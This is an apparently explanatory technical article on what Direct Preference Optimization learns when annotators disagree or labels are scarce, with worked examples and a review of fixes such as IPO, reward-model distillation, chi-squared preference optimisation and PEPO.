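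These were not comparisons of chatbot answers, though, and even a small effect can be statistically significant when researchers can draw as many samples as they like. The size of the effect is what matters for DPO, as the contrast between 0.057 and 0.002 nats shows. Triangle-curl would measure that size, but Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real comparisons to future work.

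## What does DPO learn when annotators disagree?

DPO fits a single score to labels from many people. If those people want different things, the score tracks how often each response beats the others in the dataset. The response that wins most often may not be the one most people prefer, or the one that would benefit them most on average.

### A group need not choose like its members

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Half of them give response A a score of 4, B a score of 2 and C a score of 0. The other half are indifferent and pick at random. The first half choose A over B 88% of the time, and B over C equally often, so the pooled rate for each pair is 69%. A single Bradley-Terry model that matches those two rates must predict that A beats C 83% of the time. The actual pooled rate is 74%, and it can't exceed 75% however strongly the first half prefer A, because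 the indifferent half still pick C half the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that in general no single Bradley-Terry model can represent such a mixture.

Two groups can even produce a cycle between them:

| Annotators | Scores of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8, 4, 0 | 98% | 98% | under 1% |
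| 60% | 0, 1, 2 | 27% | 27% | 88% |
| Everyone | none fit | 55% | 55% | 53% |

No annotator in this example has cyclic preferences, but the pooled preferences form a cycle because the smaller group is nearly certain about every pair, while the larger group is much surer about C over A than about the two closer pairs. If all annotators always chose the response they prefer, the larger group would win every comparison and there would be no cycle. Because of the cycle, the pooled preferences have a positive triangle-curl, and no single score fits them.

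### The score follows Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied preference labels that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They proved that a single score fitted to such labels ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a response wins when a random annotator compares it with a random alternative. The name comes from an old voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

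Training settles where the upward and downward pushes on each response's score balance. At this minimum of the loss, the win rate that the scores predict for a response, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

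The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score that can take any value for each response. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that the loss always has a minimum. Shirali and colleagues proved that DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses by Borda count, for responses drawn from any fixed distribution. The trained policy may still rarely produce the response with the highest Borda count if the reference policy hardly ever produced it.

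If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 51% of its comparisons in the table above, B 50% and C 49%. DPO therefore favours A, even though 60% of annotators prefer C and C also beats A head to head. The minority's strong preferences outweigh the majority's mild ones. At β = 0.1, DPO roughly doubles the odds of A relative to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a contrasting case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the few who need the grant need it badly. If 80% of students prefer an answer without the information by a score gap of 1, and 20% prefer an answer with it by a gap of 10, including it is better by 1.2 on average. But only 42% of the labels favour including it, so DPO learns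 a gap of 0.34 in favour of leaving it out.

A gap of 10 already makes a student's choice almost certain, so caring ten times as much wouldn't change any labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this insensitivity can also be useful, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also found that the score does rank responses by average utility when, roughly, disagreement acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The grant example breaks this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer.

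Borda count also tends to favour compromise. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups judging summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones, but DPO narrowly ranks medium first, because medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. At β = 0.1, this small margin raises their odds by about 14%, whereas a policy trained on the average reward would cut those odds by a factor of 28.

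The choice of responses to compare also affects DPO's ranking, even with unlimited data. Another of their examples has two equal-sized groups of annotators, one with scores of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses and the other with scores of 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. DPO ranks it above the first when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the order reverses when that share rises to 4%. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases. They prefer the first response to the third more often than they prefer the second to the third, and these comparisons count for more when the third is sampled more often. If all annotators shared one Bradley-Terry score, the sampling would not affect the ranking.

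Borda count's other known weaknesses carry over to DPO. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants A to win can vote against A's strongest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer it to the alternative.

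### How much average utility can DPO lose?

These examples show that DPO can rank responses badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a ratio to measure how bad the result can get. The numerator is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within a given KL divergence from the reference policy. The denominator is the average utility of the policy that the training method produces under the same limit. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users, so a distortion of 3 means that the method might deliver only a third of the achievable average utility.

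The analysis covers one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form. Under those assumptions, DPO and RLHF have the same distortion. Each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(b(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The number b sets how strongly differences in utility affect choices and is unrelated to DPO's β. If a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, b is about 4.6.

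Some loss is unavoidable. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

which is 2.34 for b = 4.6. The proof balances a small group that loves one response against a large group that barely cares, so that every pair splits 50–50. The data then contain no clue to which response is the valuable one.

If the policy can move any distance from the reference, the distortion of DPO and RLHF is at most the square of that expression, or 5.5 for b = 4.6. For large b it is at least about b, twice the unavoidable amount. A limit on KL divergence can make matters far worse, with distortion growing exponentially in b. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, and we can put numbers to it:

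| Response | Utility to 96% of users | Utility to 4% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | n/a |

Suppose nearly all comparisons involve C, but the reference policy almost never writes C. The fitted scores then depend on how A and B compare with C, and B scores slightly higher than A because of the 4% who are enthusiastic about it. The KL limit prevents the policy from producing C often, so training can only shift probability between A and B. It shifts probability to B, and users get about a fifth of the average utility that A would have given them.

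This construction depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad distortion can be when the two distributions are the same, as they are in the original DPO recipe. Developers who reuse public comparison data can't assume that the distributions match. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, distortion can be arbitrarily large for any b. Nash learning, which does not rely on a single score, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. However, these figures are all worst cases over hypothetical populations, and nobody has shown that distortion with real annotators comes close to them.

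### Coarse features hide disagreement

So far, each response has had its own score. But a real model computes scores from internal features, so two responses with the same features must get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) used this constraint to split the excess loss exactly into two parts.

Let p be the pooled probability that annotators prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart from this one. For any score r built on those features,

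excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(difference in r)).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how poorly the score matches the preferences that the features retain.

One example is the symmetric two-thirds cycle, where the best-fitting scores are equal and the excess is 0.057 nats per comparison. If the features cannot distinguish the first response from the third, the remaining preferences average out to 50% for every pair. Equal scores match these averages perfectly, so the whole excess is embedding loss. Features that separate all three responses do not reduce the excess, but all of it becomes agreement cost.

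The decomposition extends to DPO. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over tokens, so Dong and colleagues used features of each successive prefix of the response and added a technical condition on which prefixes those features can distinguish. They tested both versions on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of feature dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number.

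A model can compute any score from finer features that it could compute from the coarse features they include, so with a perfect fit, finer features cannot raise the total. Where the total did rise in that last finding, the rise must have another cause, perhaps imperfect fitting. The safer conclusion is that finer features stop helping once disagreement is the main source of error.

### Why pairwise labels hide the groups

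It is generally impossible to identify groups of annotators with different preferences from anonymous pairwise labels, so the groups can't be treated separately. For example, if half the annotators always rank A, B, C and the other half always rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50. The split is the same when everyone chooses at random, so no number of such labels is enough to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

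Rankings of three responses distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. The divided population produces only two of the six possible orders, while the indifferent one produces all six equally often. Raheja and Pochhi report that, in general, rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify hidden annotator types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with the comparison between binary and richer feedback. Some datasets, such as InstructGPT's, start as rankings, but splitting a ranking into separate pairs discards the evidence of who agreed with whom.

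Tracking which labels came from the same person also helps. In the divided population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas in the indifferent one only half do. Shirali and colleagues used pairs of labels from the same annotator to design an approximate correction to DPO's loss. Even then, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* suggests, some annotators may have no preference between two responses and disagree only because they had to choose one.

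### Training for several groups

EM-DPO is a variant of DPO that models the groups directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says it learns both the distribution of preference types and the response strategy for each. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given how well that type's policy predicts the annotator's choices. The second retrains each policy, giving more weight to the annotators who probably belong to its type.

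This produces several policies, which a developer who wants to release one model must still combine. According to Gölz and colleagues, Chidambaram's team combined them by maximising the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons determine each group's scores only up to a constant, and the choice of constant can change which group counts as worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this problem, and they recommend the plain average.

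Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on explicit reward models rather than on DPO. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores, which is wide where annotators disagree. They trained a model this way on Anthropic's public conversations, where some labels favour the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and the training data didn't show which criterion each label used. They then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

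| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling the disagreement helped only when the researchers also judged each response by its near-worst score. This nearly halved the failures but lowered accuracy by two points. The test only measured which answers the reward model scores higher, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on that model would behave. The method cannot be applied directly to DPO, because DPO's implicit reward gives each response a single number rather than a range of possible scores.

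Ordinary RLHF has the same problem, because it also gives each response a single score, though it stores that score in a separate reward model instead of in the policy. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their Borda result for explicit reward models, the distortion bounds are the same for both methods, and the split into embedding loss and agreement cost applies to both.

The two approaches do differ once developers know who belongs to which group. Developers can train a separate reward model for each group, average the scores and optimise a policy for that average. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that reaches the same policy directly, given labels from every group on every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. With two equal groups, the log-odds among those unanimous labels are the sum of the groups' score differences, which is twice the average that the policy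 needs. They also proved that no direct loss of this kind can reach the right policy if it uses the remaining labels. Separate reward models can use all the labels, but need more compute to train and more storage.

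## What happens when labels are one-sided or scarce?

Most of the results so far describe what DPO would learn from unlimited labels. A real dataset usually has only one label, or a few, for each pair of responses. A pair with a single label has an observed preference rate of 100%, whatever the annotators as a group would have chosen. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so a larger margin always fits the label better, and DPO keeps pushing the rejected response towards zero probability at any β.

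### Margins without a limit

Suppose ten annotators compare two responses and nine choose A. The best-fitting margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of A relative to B by about 3.5 billion, which is a large but finite change. If all ten choose A, or if only one person was asked, the loss, −log σ(margin), keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

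In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the example of a pair whose true preference rate is 80%. A single label always makes the pair look unanimous, and one time in five it favours the wrong response. Three labels all agree 52% of the time, and ten all agree 11% of the time.

A larger β slows training's approach to the degenerate solution but does not change that solution, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If a single margin is free to move and the step size is fixed, the number of steps needed to open a given gap between the two log-ratios grows roughly exponentially with β times that gap. So β still matters a good deal in a run of ordinary length.

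Suppose no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum as the probability of every rejected response goes to zero, provided every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. For example, if the only label prefers A to B, the model could also write C, which no annotator has seen. A policy that writes A 0.1% of the time, C the other 99.9% and never B fits the label perfectly. The data contain nothing against C, and the loss doesn't penalise the policy for making A rare if it never writes B.

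A real network shares weights across prompts instead of having a separate parameter for each response, so a label on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs. Disagreement among the labels on similar pairs can then make up for the lack of multiple labels on each pair. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is still closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and far fewer labels. How much the sharing helps depends on how closely the network can fit individual pairs.

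RLHF has the same problem in theory, since one-sided labels also imply an infinite gap between explicit rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

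### IPO: a target for the margin

Azar and colleagues traced the trouble to the log-odds. They wrote down a more general objective, ΨPO, in which the policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′ | x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution of alternatives, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the preference rate rises. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. The log-odds rise very steeply near certainty, so raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.33% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 60%. A win rate of 100% gives an infinite reward, which no KL penalty can outweigh.

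Any bounded Ψ avoids this. The simplest choice is Ψ(q) = q, which gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). A response's reward is then its Borda count. DPO's rewards put responses in the same order as their Borda counts, while IPO's rewards also have the same gaps between them. Borda counts lie between 0 and 1, so the best policy can't change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of more than e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

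IPO needs no reinforcement learning either. Its loss for one comparison is

(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/2)²,

which is the squared distance between the margin and a target of one half. (Some versions divide through by β², which doesn't move the minimum.) Ideally the target for each pair would be the difference between the two Borda counts, but the dataset doesn't list those. Azar and colleagues proved that one can put 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in its place, provided that the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution. Reading each comparison in both orders gives the margin a target of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and the two average to one half. They also proved that the average loss has a single minimum if the policy can take any form and the alternatives cover everything the reference policy can write.

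For a prompt with only two responses, the two methods settle as follows:

| Labels for A | DPO margin | DPO: change in odds at β = 0.1 | IPO margin | IPO: change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | × 58 | 0.10 | × 2.7 |
| 80% | 1.39 | × 1 million | 0.30 | × 20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | × 3.5 billion | 0.40 | × 55 |
| 100% | infinite | no limit | 0.50 | × 148 |

The small numbers on the right aren't a weakness in themselves, because a developer who wants larger changes from IPO can lower β. The important difference is in the bottom row, where going from nine in ten labels agreeing to all ten hardly changes IPO's result but removes DPO's limit altogether.

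IPO should therefore help most when each pair has few labels and the model can fit them closely. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites Azar and colleagues' own test, a synthetic problem with a few possible actions, in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. This result confirms the mathematics, but the problem is much simpler than training a language model.

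However, IPO optimises a different objective from DPO. Suppose one response beats random alternatives 99% of the time and another beats them 99.99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the second could have a much higher score, but IPO at β = 0.1 favours it by only about 10%. The size of IPO's gaps also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw, even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. IPO still gives each response a single score, so on the symmetric two-thirds cycle it stays at the reference policy, as DPO does.

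Fisch and colleagues found that adding a label that prefers one response to another can shrink the gap between them under IPO. Suppose one label prefers B to A and another prefers C to B. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts C two target gaps above A. Adding a third label that prefers C to A shrinks the distance to 1.33 target gaps, even though it agrees with the other two, because IPO fits every labelled pair to the same target gap. The smaller gap is correct by IPO's own standard, since it equals the difference in Borda counts when annotators have compared every pair. When a pair is missing, the data violate the assumption of independent draws, and IPO makes the gap too large. Public preference datasets with a few comparisons per prompt leave out many pairs.

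IPO also constrains only the gap between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this doesn't keep the probability of either response close to its value under the reference policy. Both probabilities could fall by the same factor without changing the loss.

### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues went back to an explicit reward model, but kept the reinforcement learning out. They train a reward model r on the comparisons, use it to score both responses in every pair, and then fit the policy so that its margin matches the difference in scores:

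(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − [β log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))])².

The reward model needs to score the responses only once, before policy training starts, and it can be larger than the policy. If the pairs cover every possible response and the policy can take any form, training produces the same policy as RLHF would with the same reward. This holds for any finite reward and doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, up to rescaling.

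Distillation gives each pair its own finite target. But if a flexible reward model were trained for long enough on one-sided labels, its reward gaps would also grow without bound. Distillation restores the protection that Azar and colleagues noticed in RLHF by putting the regularisation into a separate model, where developers can control it.

A reward model can also be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues added a pessimistic version that uses several. It scores each policy by its improvement over the reference under whichever reward model rates that improvement lowest, subtracts the usual KL penalty, and picks the policy with the highest score. If the set of reward models is too small, none may be close to the truth, but if it is too large, some model will rate any given change poorly and the policy will hardly move. In practice the method matches the policy to the closest reward model in the set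 and adds a second penalty, the reversed KL divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). This penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference can produce, so it rules out the degenerate solutions directly.

To test this, they used the Reddit summarisation task and PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. They first relabelled all the pairs with one reward model, the "oracle", so they could measure the true reward of the trained policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, to see which methods would learn a spurious link between length and quality.

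When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling from several reward models generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single model did best. Adding only the reversed KL penalty to DPO gave no benefit over the distillation methods, so much of the improvement seems to come from the finite targets. The good result for several models should be discounted somewhat, because Fisch and colleagues knew what the length bias was and could train the models on subsets that deliberately varied it. When they instead built the set from checkpoints of one reward model, they saw no gain.

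Without a planted bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the pessimistic method beat the starting model 65.8% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Compared directly with DPO, the pessimistic method won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while distillation from one reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, object that building a set of reward models takes too much care. They distil from one reward model and train on the preference labels at the same time. They are more concerned with near-ties than with clear winners. In about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, both responses have the same score, so labelling one the winner turns a preference that is probably close to 50% into 100%. They report higher expected rewards than both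 DPO and Fisch and colleagues' method on UltraFeedback and on summarisation.

### Over-optimisation and coverage

Even with finite margins, a policy can be over-optimised, meaning that it gets worse by human standards while its score under the learned reward keeps rising, as in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from ordinary overfitting. The policy moves towards responses that the dataset hardly covers, where the learned reward may be badly wrong, and an offline method collects no labels on them. Labelling the policy's own responses would help, but it is expensive.

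Two labels can reverse a model's behaviour even when all the reward margins are finite. Suppose the reference policy writes response A 99.9% of the time and response B 0.1%. Of 1,000 comparisons between responses drawn from it, about two will involve B. Suppose B does well in them and its estimated reward comes out 1 higher than A's, which corresponds to a preference for B of only 73%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty then writes B 96% of the time.

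The KL penalty allows this because it grows slowly. A policy that always writes B has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.69, which is less than the reward lead of 1. Huang and colleagues measure the real risk with a coverage coefficient, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from the policy π. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 1,000 for the policy that always writes B. A high value means that the policy relies on responses that are rare in the data.

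The best guarantee one can hope for from a fixed dataset is that the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. DPO doesn't have this guarantee. The number of comparisons it needs depends on the worst-covered policy in the policy class, even if a well-covered policy would be good enough. DPO may learn to favour a response that no sensible policy would use, because a few unlucky labels made it look good.

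### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues' remedy, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), adds a second penalty, the χ²-divergence. This is half the average of (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)² over responses from the reference policy. For the policy that always writes B, the divergence is about 500, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 50, compared with a reward lead of 1.

The derivation then follows DPO's. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The optimal policy under both penalties satisfies

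r(x,y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

and the last term cancels as before. The implicit reward thus changes from β log z to β(z + log z), which takes one line of code. The KL part has to stay, because the χ² penalty alone can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and the formula would then fail. Huang and colleagues also clip the margin to a fixed range.

The log z term dominates for responses that have become rarer, so χPO behaves much like DPO there, while the z term dominates for responses that have become much more common. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal χPO policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with about e^(R/β) for DPO. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, these limits are 21 and 485 million. In the example above, χPO would write B 0.9% of the time instead of 96%. It can still strongly favour a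 response that was common to begin with, because that doesn't require a large ratio.

Their theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy you like. Up to a constant factor, its shortfall in average true reward is at most

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where C is the coverage coefficient of the other policy, n the number of comparisons, V a bound on the size of the margins, |Π| the number of policies in the class and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Only the coverage of the policy that one is comparing against appears.

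The theorem's conditions are fairly demanding. Preferences must follow Bradley-Terry, both responses in every pair must come from the reference policy, and the policy class must contain the optimal χPO policy. The factor e^(2R) grows quickly, from about 55 at R = 2 to about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and choosing β without it gives a weaker bound in which C replaces √C. χPO's caution also makes it slow to adopt B if B really is the better response. This is mainly a problem on small datasets, because the β that the theorem recommends shrinks as the data grow.

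A simpler, popular fix adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to keep some probability on responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues proved that this does not give the same guarantee in general. Earlier proofs that it does assumed that any mixture of two policies in the class is also in the class, which isn't true of language models. Huang and colleagues also showed that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee when the goal is to find a Nash equilibrium for general preferences, which need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

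### When the source of the data is unknown

Public comparison data often violate the condition that the responses come from the reference policy. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see, so χPO measures distance from the wrong distribution.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which works without knowledge of the distribution the responses came from. PEPO splits the comparisons into a few separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it puts the policies' probabilities for each response on a common scale, then gives the response a probability proportional to the lowest of them. A lucky label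 can affect only the policy trained on it, so the other policies' lower probabilities keep the combination from favouring that response.

Barla and colleagues showed how χPO and PEPO differ in a test with three possible actions. The best action appeared in 93% of the dataset's draws. When the reference policy matched the dataset's frequencies, both methods beat DPO. The researchers then kept the data the same but gave the reference policy a 99.95% preference for a bad action. PEPO still found the best action, but χPO failed because the best action was rare under the reference policy and so looked risky, even though the dataset had plenty of evidence for it.

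PEPO's guarantee, like χPO's, depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. But it applies only to the tabular case, where the policy has a separate entry for every response, with no generalisation between responses. The bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is too loose to be useful for language, where there are 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens. For that many responses, the theorem also requires more than 1,500 policies, whereas the experiments used two or three.

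Those are the most relevant experiments on over-optimisation because they used ordinary public data and reasonably recent open models. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model beat its own starting point on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions with an AI judge. For every base model they tried, DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. PEPO's win rate also rose at first, but then levelled off instead of falling.

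| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be chance. But each figure comes from the method's best epoch, which a developer could identify only by running the same evaluation. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also did well on a 34-billion-parameter model, Yi-34B. In all these runs they trained small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters) and froze the original weights, so it is uncertain how the methods would compare in full training of a larger model.

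PEPO's adapters share one base model, so they take little extra memory, but generation is slower than with DPO. PEPO also produces a combination of policies rather than a single set of weights. Barla and colleagues say this makes it unsuitable as an intermediate step, which is a drawback for pipelines that train through many rounds of feedback.

### Would something simpler do?

If DPO improves at first and gets worse later, a developer can try to stop training before the decline. Developers usually choose when to stop by the loss on held-out comparisons, but Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and that higher losses often went with better responses. Stopping based on the win rate itself would avoid much of the decline. They call this impossible during training, but that seems too strong, since a developer can pause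 to sample some responses and have a judge compare them. This takes time and money, and the result depends on the judge.

Even then, training has to stop at the same point for every pair in the dataset. In a simplified model of text that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses degenerate sooner than pairs of very different ones. Training long enough for the very different pairs may therefore mean training too long for the similar ones.

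Label smoothing deals with the infinite margin more directly. It treats every label as slightly uncertain, say 90% instead of 100%, which gives every pair a target margin of ln 9, as if ten annotators had split nine to one. A near-tie therefore gets the same target as an obvious choice. Soft labels avoid this weakness by using a separate probability for each pair, taken from repeated votes or a reward model's estimate. Distillation is similar, because matching a difference in rewards amounts to matching a Bradley-Terry probability. Fisch and colleagues' results are therefore some indirect evidence for soft labels.

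Neither change addresses coverage. In the example with the rare response B, the estimated preference was already a soft 73%, and B still came to dominate despite the KL penalty. It is harder to tell whether label smoothing would work as well as the more elaborate methods in practice, because Fisch and colleagues compared theirs with DPO and IPO, and Barla and colleagues' main comparison was with DPO, χPO and DPO with a supervised term.

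## Can the loss fall while the preferred response stays or becomes unlikely?

Yes, the DPO loss can fall in both cases, because it depends only on how far the odds between two responses have moved from the reference policy's odds. It can fall while the preferred response becomes rarer and the lost probability goes to responses that no annotator has judged. A policy can also reach the minimum of the loss and still write the rejected response more often than the preferred one, if the reference policy favoured the rejected response strongly enough. RLHF's best policy does the same thing, although a 2026 paper presents this as a difference between DPO and RLHF.

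Suppose the reference policy generates the preferred response 20% of the time and the rejected one 10% of the time. After some training, these probabilities fall to 10% and 1%. The preferred response is now half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen fivefold. With β = 1, the margin is log 5, or 1.61, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.18. The total probability of all other responses has grown from 70% to 89%. A policy that generated the two responses 80% and 8% of the time would have the same loss.

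*Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss for a reference policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and shows that both probabilities can fall while the loss falls. Halving the rejected response's probability to 0.05 lowers the loss as much as doubling the preferred response's to 0.8. But the preferred response's probability can rise by at most a factor of 2.5, to 1, while the rejected response's can shrink by any factor. Most of any large margin therefore has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

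### Many policies with the same loss

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that several policies may minimise the DPO loss, but only one of them is the policy that RLHF aims for. Take the three responses from the first section's table, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that annotators only ever compare A with B. Unlimited labels fix the odds of B to A at 1.63. The RLHF policy for the true rewards would produce C 53% of the time, but a policy that produces C 1% or 99% of the time has the same DPO loss if it keeps those odds. This happens even when the margin for every compared pair is finite and correct, so it is a separate problem from the infinite margins that one-sided labels produce.

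According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the RLHF optimum is DPO's only solution if the comparisons can include every possible response. Otherwise, there can be solutions that make even the compared responses arbitrarily unlikely. Preference datasets often have just two responses per prompt, so they are far from meeting this condition. The policy that training reaches depends on the initial policy and on how the network generalises from the labelled pairs.

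To fix this, Hong and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with an energy-based one, which gives every possible response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Each response is therefore compared with all the others at once, and they report that the best fit is always unique. Their training loss, Energy Preference Alignment, works on DPO's pairs or on larger sets of responses, and they report that it consistently beat DPO on open benchmarks. The unique fit could still be wrong, though, because C's score would depend on what the method assumes about unjudged responses.

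### Why the preferred response loses probability

If every response had its own adjustable score, a small DPO step on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely. The step would raise that response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. A real language model can't adjust each response's score separately. It turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Changing the hidden embedding therefore changes the scores of all tokens.

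A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly it expresses disagreement, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training to favour "No" over "Never" lowers the hidden embedding, which reduces the score of "Never" more than that of "No" but also raises the score of "Yes". If the policy starts with "No" at 80% and the other two at 10% each, lowering the hidden embedding by 1 moves "No" to 51%, "Never" to 2% and "Yes" to 47%. The loss at β = 1 still falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token, so whether its probability rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

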